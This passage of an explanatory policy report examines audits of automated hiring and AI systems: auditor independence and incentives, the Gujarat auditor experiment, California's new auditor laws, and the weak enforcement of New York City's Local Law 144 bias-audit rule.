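One objection to a general duty is cost. A large company can spread the cost of an audit over hundreds of thousands of applications, while a small employer may hire five people a year. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also want compulsory audits, and they predict that auditing will eventually speed up AI development by increasing public trust. That may be true of the industry, but it does not help a small firm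 pay for an audit. Small employers could pay much less by sharing an audit that the vendor commissions. The auditor would then have to report results for each job, because pooling results can hide a disparity, as the pymetrics records showed.

Another objection is that auditors have no settled standards to apply. Farley and Lansang agree that the lack of accepted standards weakens current audits, and propose professional auditors under government oversight. The European delay supports the objection, because the EU set a date for its requirements before anyone had written the standards, and then had to move it. But the deadline gave the standards bodies a reason to hurry. A legislature could reduce the problem by starting with simple measurements, such as selection rates for each job, and adding more difficult tests later.

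Employers also complain that the rules differ from place to place. A company that hires in New York City, Connecticut, Illinois and California faces a compulsory bias audit, two rules that treat testing as evidence, and two sets of notice requirements in addition to the city's own. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to tailor their notices and records to each jurisdiction. A single federal law would be simpler, but the federal government is moving away from the theory of discrimination that such a law would need.

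These objections are weak against Ajunwa's record-keeping proposal. Storing applications, scores and the software version costs far less than an audit and does not require agreement on how to measure fairness. Both sides in *Mobley* could have tested their claims with such records if these had also included applicants' ages, which an employer could collect voluntarily and keep from recruiters.

### Why passing an audit does not make a system legal

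An audit covers only the issues in its scope, and the law may impose requirements beyond them. An auditor may find that a hiring tool advances men and women, and every racial group, at equal rates. But if the tool marks people down for gaps in their employment history, it may still reject applicants who stopped work because they were ill, as the plaintiffs allege in *Mobley*. An Illinois employer whose tool produces no disparities could also break the law by failing to tell employees about it.

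The audited system may differ from the one an applicant encounters. Workday says its customers configure its features, so an audit of the standard settings would not show how the software behaves at an employer that has changed them. The vendor may also have updated the software since the audit.

A US employer whose tool fails an audit may still be acting legally, because the employer can try to justify a practice that has a disparate impact. To decide whether the justification holds, a judge has to consider the job, the evidence that the tool predicts performance, and the other tools available, as well as selection rates.

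In Europe, the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard deals with, and an authority can rebut it. A system that satisfies the AI Act must still comply with equality and data protection law. If a system meets all of the Act's requirements but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, a national authority can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market.

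## Why would an organisation agree to be audited, and can it pay its own auditor?

Most organisations that use automated decision systems have no legal duty to have them audited. They therefore usually commission an audit only if a manager decides it is worth the money, which depends partly on what the auditor might find and who else might read the report.

### What an audit is worth to its client

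A vendor can repair a fault cheaply if an audit finds it before launch. After launch, the vendor may also have to compensate people and win back customers. The campaign group TechEquity Action argues that companies and consumers would both spend less on lawsuits if auditors found problems before anyone was harmed, according to *AB 1405* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a California bill on auditors.

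Companies also test their systems in response to criticism. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter later confirmed this, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

An audit can also help a vendor reassure its customers, who usually cannot inspect the software but may be sued over it. Pymetrics had its auditors write a report for its clients. Public agencies can make an assessment a condition of buying. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions legislative proposals of this kind for facial recognition. StateScoop reports that California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and civil rights violations. A good audit report would help a vendor show that it had done so.

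Finally, an audit can help prepare a legal defence. Courts in Connecticut and California may consider an employer's bias testing, and the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis notes that audits create a record of whether a company took reasonable care, though that record can also show that it did not.

### How an audit can hurt its owner

Suppose an auditor reports that a hiring tool rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, and the employer takes a year to replace it. A rejected applicant who obtains the report has statistical evidence of the disparity and proof that the employer knew. Without the report, she would have to obtain the hiring records and pay an expert to analyse them.

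For this reason, some companies have a lawyer commission the audit as part of giving legal advice, so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. Workday kept its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs in *Mobley* on this ground. In US law, privilege covers communications with the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can still ask for the hiring records and do their own analysis, provided the employer kept suitable records. Relying on privilege also means the company cannot show customers the report without risking that protection.

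An invented example shows how these incentives work. An employer thinks there is a 20% chance that its hiring tool is unlawfully biased. If it is, past applicants have claims worth $4 million, and future applicants will have claims worth another $4 million unless the employer fixes the tool. Claimants have a 10% chance of proving their case without an audit report and a 50% chance with one. An audit costs $50,000, and the employer can fix any bias it finds at no extra cost.

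| Employer's choice | Cost of audit | Expected cost of past claims | Expected cost of future claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Audit that claimants can obtain | $50,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Audit under privilege | $50,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $130,000 |

With these numbers, a secret audit is the cheapest choice and an open one is by far the most expensive. If the audit cost $100,000, the employer's cheapest choice would be not to audit. The law can make that choice more expensive, as California's does by treating a lack of testing as relevant to a discrimination claim, or remove it by making audits compulsory.

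The example assumes that the employer would want to repair the tool, but some companies profit from the fault. In the 1980s, American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking program. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. A company in that position has no reason to pay an auditor to find a fault it already knows about.

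### Safe harbours and their price

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from some legal liability if it meets certain conditions, such as passing an audit. It is meant to make organisations less afraid of looking for faults. If a safe harbour in the example above lowered the chance that a past applicant's claim succeeds from 10% to 5%, an audit would cost the employer only $90,000 in total. Future applicants would get a repaired tool, but past applicants would lose half of their expected compensation.

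California considered a safe harbour for AI developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft of the bill, under which the state Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the person suing could have tried to rebut this.

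In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove the defendant was careless. Under the early draft, she would also have had to overcome the certificate, probably with less information about the system than the certifier. Developers might have looked for the most lenient certifier. The draft called for rules on conflicts of interest and allowed certifiers to withdraw a certificate, but these safeguards would have had to work very well to justify giving a private body's opinion so much weight in court.

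Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A careful audit can still help the developer, but the court can examine how well it was done.

A narrower safe harbour might protect a company only from having its audit report used as proof of past wrongdoing, and only if it fixed the fault promptly and told the people affected. Those people would then know they had a reason to sue, and could still do so using other evidence.

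### When the client chooses, pays and briefs the auditor

An organisation that commissions an audit can influence it by choosing a firm known for lenient reports and by deciding whether to hire that firm again the next year. It also writes the brief, which can exclude the worst problem from the audit, as happened when PwC's review of Robodebt left out the accuracy of averaged debts.

An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to favour the client when the evidence is unclear, even if no one lies or offers a bribe. Competition may make the problem worse, because a strict auditor will lose clients if other firms are willing to be lenient.

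The client may also control what the public hears. Raji and colleagues cite the audit of HireVue, in which the company managed the publication of a consultant's work. Employees can be in a weaker position than consultants. Raji and colleagues note that Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to its product plans.

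In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the term "audit washing" for cases where an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company is complying with norms or laws. They compare it to greenwashing, in which a company makes cosmetic changes to look environmentally responsible.

One of their examples comes from privacy law, where settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission often require a company to pay for regular outside assessments. These usually measure the company against its own goals. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that a good result had little to do with good privacy practices. Google submitted an assessment implying perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

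A company can also mislead people with an accurate result. Clearview AI advertised its facial recognition as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this accuracy claim did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected people's photographs.

Auditors can criticise the company that pays them. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, and Megan Cacace, a lawyer. In their 89-page final report in 2020, they condemned some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Both auditors had reputations to protect, and the reports were public. But the audit covered only the United States, and Facebook's chief operating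 officer said that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. The German Marshall Fund paper concludes that the auditors were independent enough, but that nothing obliged Facebook to act on their findings.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study of factories in India by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

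The state of Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm to measure its emissions and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. The economists worked with the regulator for two years on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the factories to a new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

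The new system made several changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. The auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
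4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more accurately under the new one. Dishonest or incompetent auditors therefore could not have been the whole problem, because the same firms did better work when their incentives changed.

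The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution levels between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity and water, for extreme violations.

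The researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. A government that adopted only the cheapest change, such as central payment, might not get the same results.

### Would the Gujarat reforms work for software?

An auditor of hiring tools who depends on the vendor for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who depends on a factory. A threshold such as the four-fifths rule, which is set at an impact ratio of 0.8, would create a similar temptation. If the ratio came out at 0.78, the auditor might find a reason to regroup the data until it reached 0.81.

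Repeating a software audit could be cheaper than repeating a pollution reading. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an engineer who returns may get a different number even if nobody has cheated. A second software auditor who applies the same method to the same applicant records should get the same selection rates.

However, the records in a software audit usually come from the client, whereas in Gujarat the auditor measured the chimney's emissions directly. If a vendor leaves out the employer with the worst results, a second auditor using the same records will reach the same wrong answer as the first. Anyone checking software audits would need to take data straight from the system, or contact a sample of applicants and confirm that they appear in the records.

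Gujarat's auditors also had legal limits to measure against. It is possible to reward an auditor for an accurate soot reading, but much harder to reward one for a sound judgement about whether a game measures anything relevant to a job, because two honest experts may disagree about that. The reforms would probably work best for simple measurements, such as selection rates and error rates, and less well for audits that consist mostly of judgements.

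Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can replace one another. A specialist in hiring software may know little about medical algorithms, so an authority would have to assign auditors within each field, and a small field might have only two or three auditors. Vendors would also want strict confidentiality rules before showing their code to an auditor they did not choose.

The largest difference is that Gujarat required the audits and had a regulator that could act on them. If an audit is voluntary, a vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can cancel. Central assignment is therefore a reform for compulsory audits. The effect on pollution in Gujarat also gives little reason to expect software companies to change their products if no authority would penalise them for a bad result.

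### Who pays in other fields

Raji and colleagues compare audit systems in finance, environmental protection, transport, health care and other fields. They look at how each system chooses what to audit, how it protects auditors' independence, what access and legal protection auditors get, what professional standards they must follow, and what must happen after the audit. Almost all have specific standards, such as the federal rules for labelling food organic.

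The systems vary more in who does the work and who pays. Private auditors check the safety of children's toys, while public inspectors visit nursing homes. Public inspectors do not depend on the organisations they inspect for income, but governments can afford only so many of them. They therefore tend to inspect where there has been a complaint or the risk seems high, rather than everywhere. Relying on complaints would work poorly for hiring tools, because rejected applicants seldom know enough to make one.

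Public funding does not ensure that auditors ask the right questions either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had no financial reason to protect facial recognition vendors, yet it tested their systems for years without comparing demographic groups. It made that comparison only after outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem with the Gender Shades audit. It then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

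Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would itself be audited, has suggested funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund, so that they would not depend on any one developer. This proposal, from its framework for advanced AI as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, falls between public inspection and private contracts. Evaluators would also publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, subject to confidentiality rules. Pooled funding resembles the central payment in Gujarat, but developers would keep much of their influence if they could still choose their evaluators.

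### What California's new laws do

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set rules for AI auditors. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit.

The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. It must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and under the law no developer has to hire one of these organisations to operate in California.

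A verification organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The company therefore cannot offer a bonus for a pass, but it can still hire a different organisation next time.

The second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The definition probably excludes journalists and academics who test a product from the outside, because they examine what the system does and not the company's internal controls.

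A registered auditor must not:

- audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a relationship;
- audit a system or process that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company;
- assign someone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or who materially took part in it.

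Individual auditors must not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit. They may accept one as soon as they have finished, so an auditor who hopes for a job with the client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions the job until the audit is over. An earlier draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have made them wait 12 months. US rules on financial audits are stricter for top jobs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or certain senior finance officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

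The law also bars an auditing firm from using an employment contract to stop employees from telling the authorities that the firm itself is breaking the auditing rules, and from punishing those who do. This protection does not cover an employee who reveals that the client's software discriminates, although California's general whistleblower law might.

Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and give the client a signed report. The report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in the information the auditor received. This would help a reader notice if the brief was too narrow, but the law does not require the auditor or the client to publish the report. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can satisfy the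 rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

Both laws changed considerably on the way, so descriptions of earlier drafts can be misleading.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit | Certified developer presumed to have taken reasonable care | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
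| Who oversees verification organisations | A new commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Auditor taking a job with the client | Banned until 12 months after the audit | Banned during the audit |
| Registration of auditors | From January 2027 | From January 2029 |

The California rules are modest compared with the Gujarat reforms. The client still selects, pays and briefs its auditor, and nobody has to repeat a sample of audits. The ten-year rule on evidence would at least make such checks possible if the state decided to pay for them.

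A separate law, SB 1119, signed a day later, does require companies that operate companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

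### Arguments for and against the California laws

Supporters mainly wanted to create a supply of trustworthy auditors before the state came to rely on them. California legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory audits and then dropped them, including from laws on frontier models and companion chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could be an auditor, what standards auditors should apply and how to ensure their independence. The campaign group Oakland Privacy said a registry would also help businesses that had never commissioned an audit to find a qualified auditor.

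OpenAI supported both laws and called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that California had to act because the federal government was unable or unwilling to.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. It objected to California creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another technology industry group, warned that companies working across the country could face incompatible ideas of best practice, and pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. This concern is reasonable. The final version of SB 813 partly addresses it by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable and to accept audits done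 for similar purposes elsewhere.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813 that would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI. Legislators dropped the commission. A group of industry associations also opposed the whistleblower rules in AB 1405, arguing that existing law protected employees and that overlapping rules might confuse them.

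Industry groups also argued in 2025 that AI auditing was too immature to regulate in this way. The Business Software Alliance complained that the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. This is a weak objection to AB 1405, which supplies some of the missing rules of conduct and does not require any company to buy an audit. But the law does little about the shortage of standards, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised ones only where they exist.

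## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

Unlike California, which set rules for AI auditors before requiring most companies to hire one, New York City required the audits first. In late 2021 its council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit of it every year and publish the results. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

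The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the law was meant to let applicants read the audits and avoid employers whose tools looked biased. Employers would then want fairer tools, and vendors would have a reason to build them. The law was also meant to create a market for auditors.

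### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates what it calls "automated employment decision tools". An employer may use one to fill a job in the city only on these conditions:

1. An independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year.
2. The employer has posted a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website.
3. The employer tells applicants about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, and says which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

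If the tool advances or rejects people, the auditor reports the selection rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone in the data. In both cases the auditor calculates the impact ratios. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must state how many applicants they excluded because their race or sex was unknown.

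The law sets no passing score. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold, and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes early news reports that companies would have to prove their hiring software was not sexist or racist, which the law does not require.

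The law also does not require auditors to examine age, disability or pregnancy, so an audit under it would not have produced the rejection rates by age that are missing from *Mobley v. Workday*.

An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the cost of ignoring it is unclear. They also note that the law gives applicants no right to sue.

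### How the scope narrowed

The council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces the law. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it after a public hearing, and revised it again after a second hearing in January 2023. The department published the final rule that April.

Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the law changed substantially between its introduction and its enforcement. The original plan put the duty to audit on the companies that develop and sell hiring tools. The final law put it on employers and employment agencies. It also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the department's rule reads this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer:

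- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other single factor, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. One interviews whoever gets the highest scores. The other weights the software's score at 40% and a recruiter's opinion at 60%. The law requires only the first employer to have an audit, so someone who applied to both would be protected at only one.

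One of Groves's interviewees, who worked for a company that prepares clients for audits, blamed the narrower scope on a "quite heavy lobby from the larger employment companies". The city's limited jurisdiction may also have played a part, since Wright and colleagues point out that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The change made audits harder to carry out, because most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the software or the data used to train it.

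Some vendors decided that the law did not apply to them. Criteria, which sells tests for job applicants, told the city that it was unaffected because its tests used no AI or machine learning, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*. Criteria may have been wrong, since the law's definition also mentions statistical modelling and data analytics, but employers and vendors are the first to decide whether the law covers them.

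### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13; only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

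The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the rule does not cover. It might also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so they cannot calculate the compliance rate. If only 14 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, all 14 published an audit, but if 140 did, 90% of them failed to.

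The researchers also contacted the employers to check whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. The study was limited because the researchers drew the sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and because the students did not submit applications, so they would not have seen notices sent only to applicants.

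Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. A report can contain several audits because an employer may use more than one tool, or use one tool for several jobs.

They found audits for about ten companies in the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest US companies by revenue), or about 2%. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track job applications, and such software often includes automated screening. But many of these companies may not use it for jobs in New York, or may not give it enough weight for the law to apply. So, as with the Cornell results, the low figure may not mean that companies broke the law.

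The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the researchers had to look for each one separately. Some employers and auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but found 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Employers may have ignored the yearly requirement, stopped using the tool, or posted the new report somewhere the researchers did not look.

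### What the published audits left out

Applicants do not have to tell an employer their race or sex, and many do not. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, more applicants had missing information than complete information. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the impact ratios, which can turn a failing result into a passing one.

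Suppose, for example, that a tool screens 1,600 applicants. It advances 500 of the 1,000 who say they are white and 180 of the 400 who say they are Black. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.9. The other 200 applicants did not state their race.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest selection rates a group could really have:

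lowest rate = S ÷ (N + x)

highest rate = (S + x) ÷ (N + x)

Here N is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, S is the number of those the tool advanced, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The lowest and highest rates both assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lowest also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the highest that it advanced them all. The table applies these assumptions to the example, keeping the white selection rate at 50%.

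| Who the 200 unknown applicants are | Black applicants advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 180 of 400 | 45% | 0.90 |
| All Black, all rejected | 180 of 600 | 30% | 0.60 |
| All Black, all advanced | 380 of 600 | 63% | 1.27 |
| Half Black, 15 of those 100 advanced | 195 of 500 | 39% | 0.78 |

The two extreme cases are unlikely, but the last row shows that the tool could fail the four-fifths rule under a less extreme assumption. If the tool had advanced all 200 and all of them were Black, white applicants would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.79.

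When the researchers applied the formula to audits that reported how much information was missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else. They doubt that either assumption is realistic. The results show that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to count as a pass, but not that most of the tools were biased.

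The law does not require auditors to report the selection rate of applicants who did not state their race, but doing so would be quite easy and would reduce this uncertainty. If the audit showed that the tool in the example had advanced about half of these applicants, readers would know that it had not rejected them all.

The choice of data caused other problems. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the rule allows auditors to pool records from different employers and different jobs. Pooling can hide disparities, as the Stanford-led study of pymetrics found. It also makes it hard to learn anything about a particular employer. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and for 62% of the audits they could not identify the job. The consultancy DCI audited HireVue tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer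 and Burlington, and the reports these employers posted contained some identical figures, probably because they drew on the same underlying analysis.

Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit. The researchers found one audit in which a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such scores will show no consistent bias, however biased the tool is, because the tool did not produce them. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

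The scoring rate has a different weakness, because it counts everyone who scores above the median and employers rarely interview all of them. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 140 from one group and 60 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

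How common low ratios seem in the audits that employers did publish depends on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, who had a larger and later collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings can both be true because an audit that covers every combination of race and sex contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing men with women overall.

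### How the city enforced the law

During the first two years of enforcement, the department mostly waited for complaints. Its commissioner at the time gave the city council some of the reasons in June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said that it had not had a significant number of complaints and planned to continue with an "education-first approach".

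The low number of complaints is not reassuring, because the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that applicants often could not recognise a violation and report it. The Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

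The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one possible breach. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17. These concerned matters such as audit quality, the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

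This comparison suggests that the department missed a lot, but it does not show how common violations were across the city. The 32 companies came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers with published audits, so the sample could not include a company that had illegally published nothing. The 17 findings were also only potential breaches, which nobody had fully investigated.

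The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, track them better, review audits more closely, interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported violations, and it would not commit to investigating all 17 possible breaches. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and gains business from stricter enforcement, but their account of the city's reply is more detailed than DLA Piper's and shows how much the department refused to do.

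These refusals matter because the law depends on finding employers that have disclosed nothing. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to start investigations itself. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could do more to resolve null compliance under the existing law.

Enforcement may have become more likely in 2026. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner near the start of the year. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm names algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring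 tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department now has more capacity and a stated intention to enforce, but its other targets, including personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, will compete for its attention.

### Did the law inform applicants?

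The law has done little for applicants so far. The Cornell students had training and knew what to look for, but they often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy policies and diversity statements. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

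An applicant who finds an audit may not be able to use it. None of the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues examined explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports did not even have to mention that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Only three notices described the types of data the tool used.

Before the law took effect, Stoyanovich (2023), a computer scientist who commented on the draft rules, warned the city that its rule-making dealt almost entirely with the audits and neglected the notices. She wanted employers to tell applicants what a tool was screening for, specifically enough that they could act on it. This would probably have helped applicants more than an impact ratio, because someone who learns that a tool penalises gaps in employment can explain hers, but she can't change her racial group's selection rate.

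Applicants also lack a real alternative. Employers must notify them that they can ask for a different selection process, but do not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. Even applicants who are assessed by human recruiters instead cannot tell whether this improves their chances, because nobody has audited the recruiters.

### Did it reduce bias?

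Groves concludes that the law failed to curb unjust hiring practices. Wright and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that nobody can know whether it reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. The evidence better supports the second conclusion, because measuring a change would require comparable results for the same tools over several years, and most of the published audits do not even give the date when the employer began using the tool.

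The published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. A fine under Local Law 144 may cost an employer much less than a discrimination lawsuit, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiffs. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. These are recollections, but they fit with the Cornell study, which found very few low ratios. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool.

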